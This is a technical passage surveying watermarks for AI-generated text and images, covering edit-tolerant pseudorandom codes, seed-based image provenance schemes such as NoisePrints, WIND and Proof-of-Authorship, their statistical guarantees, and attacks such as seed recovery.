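One insertion at the front of a text defeats ordinary parity checks. The check on positions 2, 5, 7 and 11 then covers the bits that were at 1, 4, 6 and 10, so it passes only about half the time. Several teams have since designed codes that tolerate a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions wherever an attacker makes them. The limit is necessary. Christ, Golowich and colleagues explain that if an attacker can turn any response into a random one of equal quality, no watermark survives every quality-preserving change.

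Golowich and Moitra's 2024 code tolerates a constant fraction of such edits. Each symbol identifies a position in a hidden binary codeword, so it carries the same information wherever it appears in the text. The alphabet must grow with the desired security, and each token's entropy must be at least a constant fraction of the maximum for that alphabet. For an alphabet of 50,000 tokens, that maximum is 15.6 bits, far above the one bit per word of realistic text. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating groups of tokens as single symbols, which enlarges the alphabet but does not make the text less predictable.

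In December 2025, Christ, Golowich and colleagues built a code that uses only two symbols and tolerates a constant fraction of edits. They start with a standard error-correcting code, shuffle the positions with a secret permutation, relabel the symbols at each position with another secret permutation, and add noise. They show that omitting the shuffling, the relabeling or the noise can make the code insecure. The watermark survives even if the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power.

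Its pseudorandomness depends on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, which the researchers show follows from a conjecture already used elsewhere in cryptography. The edit rate that the watermark is guaranteed to survive is also very small for predictable text. This rate is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides the rate by about 128.

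This code works only with a secret key, because publishing the permutations would expose its structure. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (Huang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) gives the first public-key code with two symbols for such edits. Its method randomly repeats some bits as it copies a string. If two strings are k edits apart, their copies often differ in only about k² positions, so the method turns insertions and deletions into substitutions.

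Encode runs this procedure backwards. It starts with a parity-check codeword, flips up to about a quarter of the bits to make it a possible copy, and works out the shorter string that would produce it. The detector runs the procedure forwards on each stretch of the text and counts the parity checks. Because the damage grows with k², the share of edited bits that the proof covers shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer. If the limit were the square root of the length, for example, the proof would cover 100 edits in 10,000 bits (1%) and 1,000 edits in a million bits (0.1%).

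| Code | Edits that the proof covers | Symbols | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity checks, 2024 | Substitutions chosen by an attacker, at any rate below half | 0 and 1 | LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
| Parity checks with majority blocks, 2024 | Random substitutions at any rate below half, and random deletions at any rate below 100% | 0 and 1 | LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |
| Symbols as positions, 2024 | A constant fraction of any edits | An alphabet that grows with security | Certain simple functions look random |
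| Permuted codes, December 2025 | A constant fraction of any edits, even by an attacker with the key | 0 and 1 | Permuted codes conjecture |
| Parity checks with randomised copying, May 2026 | Any edits, but a shrinking share of longer texts | 0 and 1 | LPN, or LPN and planted XOR |

### Tests on real language models

The results in the table are theorems, and the papers on attacker-chosen insertions and deletions report no experiments with language models. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first implementation of Christ and Gunn's text watermark on a real model, a version of DeepSeek. Each check in that implementation covers only three bits, which makes detection easier.

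The detector did not find the watermark at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.4, it detected 60% of watermarked texts, but the texts were hard to read and often mixed languages. It detected more at 1.6 and 1.8, but the text was nearly unreadable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scheme is impractical for text because readable output has too little entropy. The same codes work much better in images, where the starting noise is random regardless of the prompt.

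Chao and colleagues tested a simplified code-based watermark on Llama-3-8B, which isn't fine-tuned for chat. The watermark's detector compares the text with a known sequence of codewords instead of testing hidden checks, so the results don't measure Christ and Gunn's provable scheme. They also tested their own design, which turns the preceding token into a five-bit message, encodes it as a 12-bit codeword and uses the codeword to choose the first 12 bits of the next token. The table shows detection rates for 150-token texts at a p-value below one in a million.

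| Change to the text | Known sequence of codewords | Codewords from the preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 80.4% |
| 20% of tokens replaced at random | 41.5% | 59.0% |
| 20% of tokens deleted at random | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Translated into Russian and back | 0.8% | 48.6% |
| Paraphrased by the same model | 15.8% | 37.6% |

Error correction improved detection modestly. When Chao and colleagues removed it from their design, detection of unaltered text fell from 80.4% to 76.6%, and detection after deletions fell from 67.9% to 60.4%. After deletions, most of the design's advantage over the known sequence comes from computing the codewords from nearby text. Like other watermarks with a short window, this one is not undetectable.

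## The same idea in images: the starting noise as evidence

Image generators also start from a seed. A diffusion model begins with an array of random numbers, the initial noise, and removes a little noise at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Many samplers use no other randomness, so the same seed, prompt, model and settings give the same picture. An exact-match test would work on an untouched file but fail once somebody saved the picture again as a JPEG, because compression slightly changes most of the pixels.

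Pixel values, unlike words, can be nearly correct, so a detector can measure how similar a picture is to the one predicted from the seed and accept it if the similarity is above some threshold.

### Why a picture resembles its noise

Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 2, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, but its latent has only 16,384 numbers. A small network called the decoder turns the latent into pixels, and another called the encoder turns pixels back into a latent. The initial noise has the same shape as the latent, so a detector can compare the two number by number.

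The usual measure is cosine similarity. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose the noise is (1.2, −0.5, 0.3, −1.0) and the latent is (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, −0.4). Their similarity is 0.83. If compression changes the latent to (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, −0.4), half of its numbers no longer match the original latent, but the similarity to the noise only falls to 0.79.

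Four numbers are too few to prove anything, because short unrelated lists often look alike. With d numbers, the similarity between unrelated noise samples varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.008 for 16,384 numbers. *NoisePrints* (Goren, Katzir and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.482 between Stable Diffusion 2.0 pictures and their own initial noise, which is about 62 standard deviations above zero.

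They explain this by how far the model moves each array. A diffusion model has to turn a cloud of possible noise arrays into a cloud of possible pictures, and it tends to do so without moving any array much further than necessary. For a noise array x and a latent y,

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩

where ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products. The lengths ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ vary little, so a short move means a large sum of products and a high similarity. No theorem guarantees that every diffusion model behaves like this, and the resemblance is uneven. Goren and colleagues found it stronger in detailed foregrounds than in smooth backgrounds.

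### NoisePrints

Goren and colleagues used this resemblance to let creators prove that a picture is theirs. The creator picks a secret seed, puts it through a cryptographic hash function, and uses the result to generate the initial noise. The model then runs as usual, so the watermark doesn't change the pictures. To claim a picture, the creator gives it to a verifier along with the seed. The verifier recomputes the noise, encodes the picture, and checks whether the cosine similarity between the noise and the encoded picture reaches a threshold τ. The verifier needs the encoder, which developers often publish and reuse, but not the prompt or the diffusion model.

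The threshold follows from geometry. Random noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so the chance that it points close to a given picture is the same for every picture, including photographs and drawings:

P(similarity ≥ τ) ≤ exp(−(d − 1)τ² / 2)

Only the seed has to be random, as in the tests on text that compare one key with random keys. Goren and colleagues use the exact version of this formula to set the false positive rate at 2⁻¹²⁸. The last column of the table gives the average similarity, measured in standard deviations of unrelated noise.

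| Model | Numbers in the latent | Threshold | Average similarity | Pictures that pass | Standard deviations above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 16,384 | 0.102 | 0.482 | 100% | 62 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 65,536 | 0.051 | 0.431 | 99% | 110 |
| Flux-schnell | 262,144 | 0.026 | 0.197 | 99% | 101 |
| Flux-dev | 262,144 | 0.026 | 0.202 | 99% | 103 |
| Wan 2.1 (video) | 1,297,920 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 100% | 77 |

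The similarity is lower in the larger models, but so is the threshold, because the similarity between unrelated noise samples stays closer to zero when there are more numbers to compare.

One prompt, asking for a minimalist logo for a logistics company, produced pictures that failed on both Stable Diffusion XL and Flux-schnell. The pictures were mostly large plain areas, which retain little trace of the noise. Such pictures are the visual equivalent of a stock answer, and the software could warn the user when it produces one.

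Goren and colleagues then damaged pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 in six ways. They multiplied the brightness or contrast by up to four, blurred the pictures, added noise, compressed them to JPEG quality 10, and shrank them to as little as a fifth of their size and then enlarged them. As long as the pictures still looked reasonable, the test recognised more than 90% of them, even at the 2⁻¹²⁸ threshold. An older scheme did better under the heaviest blur and noise, which left the pictures badly distorted.

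The test also held up well when a different diffusion model added noise to the pictures and then removed it, a common attack on watermarks. An attack designed to weaken the resemblance did more harm, though it harmed three rival watermarks more.

*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) argues that rankings like this don't settle which watermark is better. The rival schemes estimate the initial noise by running the diffusion model backwards, a process called inversion, so their scores also depend on the model, the number of steps and the quality of the inversion. NoisePrints avoids inversion, which also makes it faster. Checking a Flux-dev picture took about 0.16 seconds, compared with almost 34 seconds for the rivals.

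### Rotated copies and rival claims

Rotating or cropping a picture moves its details away from the matching parts of the noise, much as an inserted word shifts the rest of a text. Gesny and Giboulot call resistance to such changes an open problem for watermarks in the initial noise. Goren and colleagues address such changes through a dispute procedure, in which each claimant submits a picture, a seed and, if necessary, a transformation that aligns the other side's picture with their own.

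Suppose a thief rotates an artist's picture by 20 degrees and publishes it. The artist submits the original, the seed and a 20-degree rotation in the opposite direction. The verifier checks the artist's seed against the original, then turns the thief's copy back and checks the seed against that. A claimant who passes both checks wins if the other side does not. In tests with rotations of up to 45 degrees, and with crops to between 60% and 90% of the original, software estimated the change and reversed it. All the realigned pictures passed, with average similarities of 0.383 and 0.419.

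A cleverer thief could add a faint pattern that resembles the noise from their own seed. The altered copy would pass with the thief's seed, but the artist's original would not, so the artist would still win. If the thief also erased the artist's signal from the copy, neither side would pass both checks and the dispute would remain unresolved.

The same trick works on a photograph. The added pattern needs only about a tenth of the strength of the encoded picture to reach the threshold of 0.102. Passing the test therefore does not show that a model made the picture, and Goren and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for telling real pictures from generated ones. The 2⁻¹²⁸ limit assumes that people guess seeds for a fixed picture, so it does not cover people who can alter the picture to match a seed.

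Revealing the seed in one dispute would let anyone who saw it make the same claim later. Goren and colleagues therefore built a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a claimant prove they know a suitable seed without revealing it. Part of the seed is a public statement of ownership, which ties the proof to one person. For a latent of 266,000 numbers, the prototype splits the calculation into about 380 pieces. One machine processing them in sequence would need about five minutes to create the proof and less than three minutes to check it.

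### Searching for an unknown seed

NoisePrints requires someone to supply a seed, but a company that finds a picture online and wants to know whether its model made it has no particular seed to try. *Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced WIND, a scheme designed for this case. The company chooses each picture's initial noise from a fixed set of N arrays, which it computes by hashing an index number together with a long secret. To check a picture, it estimates the initial noise by inversion and looks for the closest array in the set.

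Inversion recovers much more of the starting noise than is visible in the picture. The recovered noise had an average similarity of 0.888 to the correct array and 0.000 to unrelated ones. Arabi and colleagues then had a diffusion model regenerate pictures 50 times in a row, which reduced the similarity to 0.121. Their detector still picked the right array out of 10,000 every time. The best of 10,000 unrelated arrays would typically score only about 0.03, well below 0.121. Trying many arrays adds terms to the union bound, but with a gap this large, computing time is the bigger problem.

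A simple search makes N comparisons, one for each array. An index that groups similar arrays can reduce this to roughly the logarithm of N, but it uses more memory. WIND instead divides the set into M groups and labels each group with a faint pattern added to the noise, so the detector searches only N/M arrays. With 100,000 arrays in 32 groups, one check took about 22 seconds on a single graphics card.

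The label is easier to damage than the noise. With 2,048 groups, the quick search identified only 6% of pictures that had been cropped and enlarged, while a search of all the groups identified 93%. Adding the label also changes the distribution of the pictures, so the faster version is no longer distortion-free. Even without labels, a company has to reuse arrays after making N pictures, which causes the same loss of variety as in text.

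### Proof-of-Authorship

In *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, presented at the CCS security conference in November 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang return to the original plan of regenerating the output and comparing. Their scheme uses no secrets. The image's author registers a public identity, and the software computes the seed by hashing this identity with the prompt, the settings and some random bits. Changing the random bits gives a new picture for the same prompt.

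To claim a picture found online, the author gives all of this information to an adjudicator, who regenerates the original and encodes the contested picture. The score is the average of the entry-by-entry products of the two pictures' latents. A forger can copy the prompt and settings, but a different identity gives a different seed, and nobody can make a good hash function produce a chosen result.

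The adjudicator also estimates how often a picture from an unrelated seed would score as highly. It generates thousands of other pictures from the same prompt with other seeds and compares each one with the original. If the prompt almost dictates the picture, or someone has rigged the model to produce a particular one, unrelated seeds also give similar pictures. The adjudicator then reports a high chance of an accidental match, and the claim fails.

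Lee and colleagues tested the scheme on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL with 100 prompts and eight conditions, including added noise, JPEG compression and small geometric changes. Across 4,800 decisions at three levels of strictness, the adjudicator accepted no false claims and wrongly rejected one valid claim, for a picture compressed to JPEG quality 10. However, the rotations were at most 3 degrees, far milder than in the NoisePrints tests, and the adjudicator was given the exact transformation to reverse.

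Unlike NoisePrints, the scheme requires the original model, so nobody can check a claim if the model hasn't been kept. Settling one dispute also takes thousands of generated images. But the author has no secret to lose, and anyone with the model can repeat the procedure.

### Testing the 2⁻⁵⁰ figure

The strictest setting requires the chance of an accidental match to be at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Counting matches directly would take more than a quadrillion pictures. Lee and colleagues instead fit a curve to the scores of a much smaller sample and read the probability from its tail. For a target probability α and a permitted failure rate δ, the sample size is

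n = ln²(1/α) × ln(1/δ)

With α = 2⁻⁵⁰ and δ = 0.001, this gives 34.66² × 6.91, or about 8,300 pictures, close to 2¹³. Their theorem shows only how fast n has to grow, and the formula sets the unknown constant factor to 1.

This saving rests on the assumption that high scores become rarer at least exponentially fast. Lee and colleagues prove that this holds if the individual numbers in the latents have tails no heavier than a bell curve's. They then choose a specific family of curves, the generalised normal distribution, whose density is proportional to

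exp(−(|x − μ| / γ)^β), with β ≥ 1

The fit determines the centre μ, the width γ and the shape β. A β of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and a β of 1 gives a tail that falls off exponentially. The proof doesn't show that the scores belong to this family, so that assumption needs evidence from actual images.

Across 100 prompts, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves averaged 0.012. That is a good fit for ordinary scores, but 0.012 is more than ten trillion times as large as 2⁻⁵⁰, so it is almost no evidence of how well the curve fits the tail. A more relevant test fitted the curve to 2¹⁰ pictures per prompt and compared its predictions with 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) fresh ones. At probabilities around 2⁻¹⁷, the fitted curve was too optimistic by a factor of almost four for the worst prompt. However, the adjudicator uses a cautious upper limit instead of the curve, and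 this limit was 4 to 16 times too high, which makes claims harder to prove. For any one prompt, the observed frequency at such low probabilities depends on only the one or two highest scores.

Nobody has tested the remaining range from 2⁻¹⁷ to 2⁻⁵⁰, a factor of more than eight billion. Suppose the true scores follow a bell curve down to 2⁻¹⁷ and fall off only exponentially after that. Such scores satisfy the basic assumption and would pass the same test, but a score that the bell curve puts at 2⁻⁵⁰ would have a true probability of about 2⁻⁴¹, some 600 times higher. That is about one in two trillion, which is still very strong evidence against coincidence, so the practical conclusion would probably hold even if the stated figure were wrong.

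Without an assumption about the tail, the same 8,300 pictures would support only a much weaker claim. If none of them scored as high as the contested picture, the adjudicator could say with 99.9% confidence that the chance of an accidental match is below one in 1,200. Reaching 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, would take more than seven million pictures. NoisePrints avoids this problem because it compares a picture with random noise, whose distribution is known exactly, while Proof-of-Authorship compares it with other pictures.

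The 2⁻⁵⁰ limit also applies to each attempt, so a forger who tries 2³⁰ seeds has up to a one in a million chance of success.

### When the seed has only 32 bits

These calculations assume that the software can produce a vast number of different noise arrays. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the common software could not. On an ordinary processor, the standard random number generator in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, kept only the last 32 bits of the seed, so even a 64-bit seed gave one of only about 4.3 billion possible arrays. One reference program for Stable Diffusion 3.5 chose from only 100,000 seeds.

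The researchers collected 895 pictures from CivitAI, a site where people share generated images, often with their seeds. About 95% of the seeds effectively fell within a 32-bit range. They then took 50 pictures whose noise came from the affected generator and recovered all 50 published seeds from the pictures alone. A stranger can recognise the right seed by the same resemblance that a creator uses to prove a claim.

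They were concerned about prompt theft, which becomes easier once the seed is known. A stranger who recovers a seed used as a watermark can also make the same claim as the creator. Both would pass every check in the NoisePrints procedure, so it would not resolve the dispute.

Hashing a long secret prevents this. A 256-bit secret has too many possible values to search, and even someone who estimates the noise accurately can't work backwards through the hash function to the secret, or choose convenient noise first and then find a secret that produces it. In WIND, hashing also means that learning one array reveals nothing about the others.

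Hashing a 32-bit seed adds little protection, because a searcher can hash all 4.3 billion possible seeds too. The generator must also use the whole hash. Lee and colleagues compute a long seed but pass it to PyTorch's generator, which they say doesn't need to be cryptographically secure. If that generator ran in the 32-bit mode that Mächtle and colleagues describe, a random seed would reproduce the author's noise with probability 2⁻³², so the 2⁻⁵⁰ figure could not be correct, however well the curve fitted.

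Mächtle and colleagues recommend a cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed. It makes the noise about eight times more slowly, but this step takes less than 0.04% of the time needed to make a picture. The change can't protect pictures already published.

### What carries over to text

NoisePrints works much like the detector from Kuditipudi and colleagues, which scores each token against its random number. Both add up many small agreements, but there are fewer in text. A picture from Stable Diffusion 2 has 16,384 numbers to compare, whatever the prompt, while a 200-token reply has only 200, many of them too predictable to provide much evidence.

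Regenerating an output and comparing it with the original is harder to apply to text than to images. A small rounding error normally changes a picture only slightly, so the adjudicator's copy can differ from the original and still score highly. Text lacks this tolerance because one changed token can alter the rest of the reply.

A detector could instead compare meanings, which software can represent as lists of numbers that change gradually as the text changes. But the seed influences a text's meaning much less than it influences a picture's layout. Mächtle and colleagues found that changing the seed altered a picture's latent about four times as much as changing one style term in the prompt. Language models, by contrast, often give similar answers to the same question whatever the seed, so a close match in meaning would be weak evidence of which seed produced the text.

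Lost positions are also easier to recover in pictures. A rotation or crop moves everything together, and an angle, a scale and a shift describe it completely. In text, an editor can delete words anywhere, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to delete ten tokens from a text of 200. A detector that allows for all of them is far more likely to find a match by chance than one that allows only for rotations and crops.

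A text provider could create seeds the same way the image schemes do, by hashing a long secret or binding the seed to a registered author.
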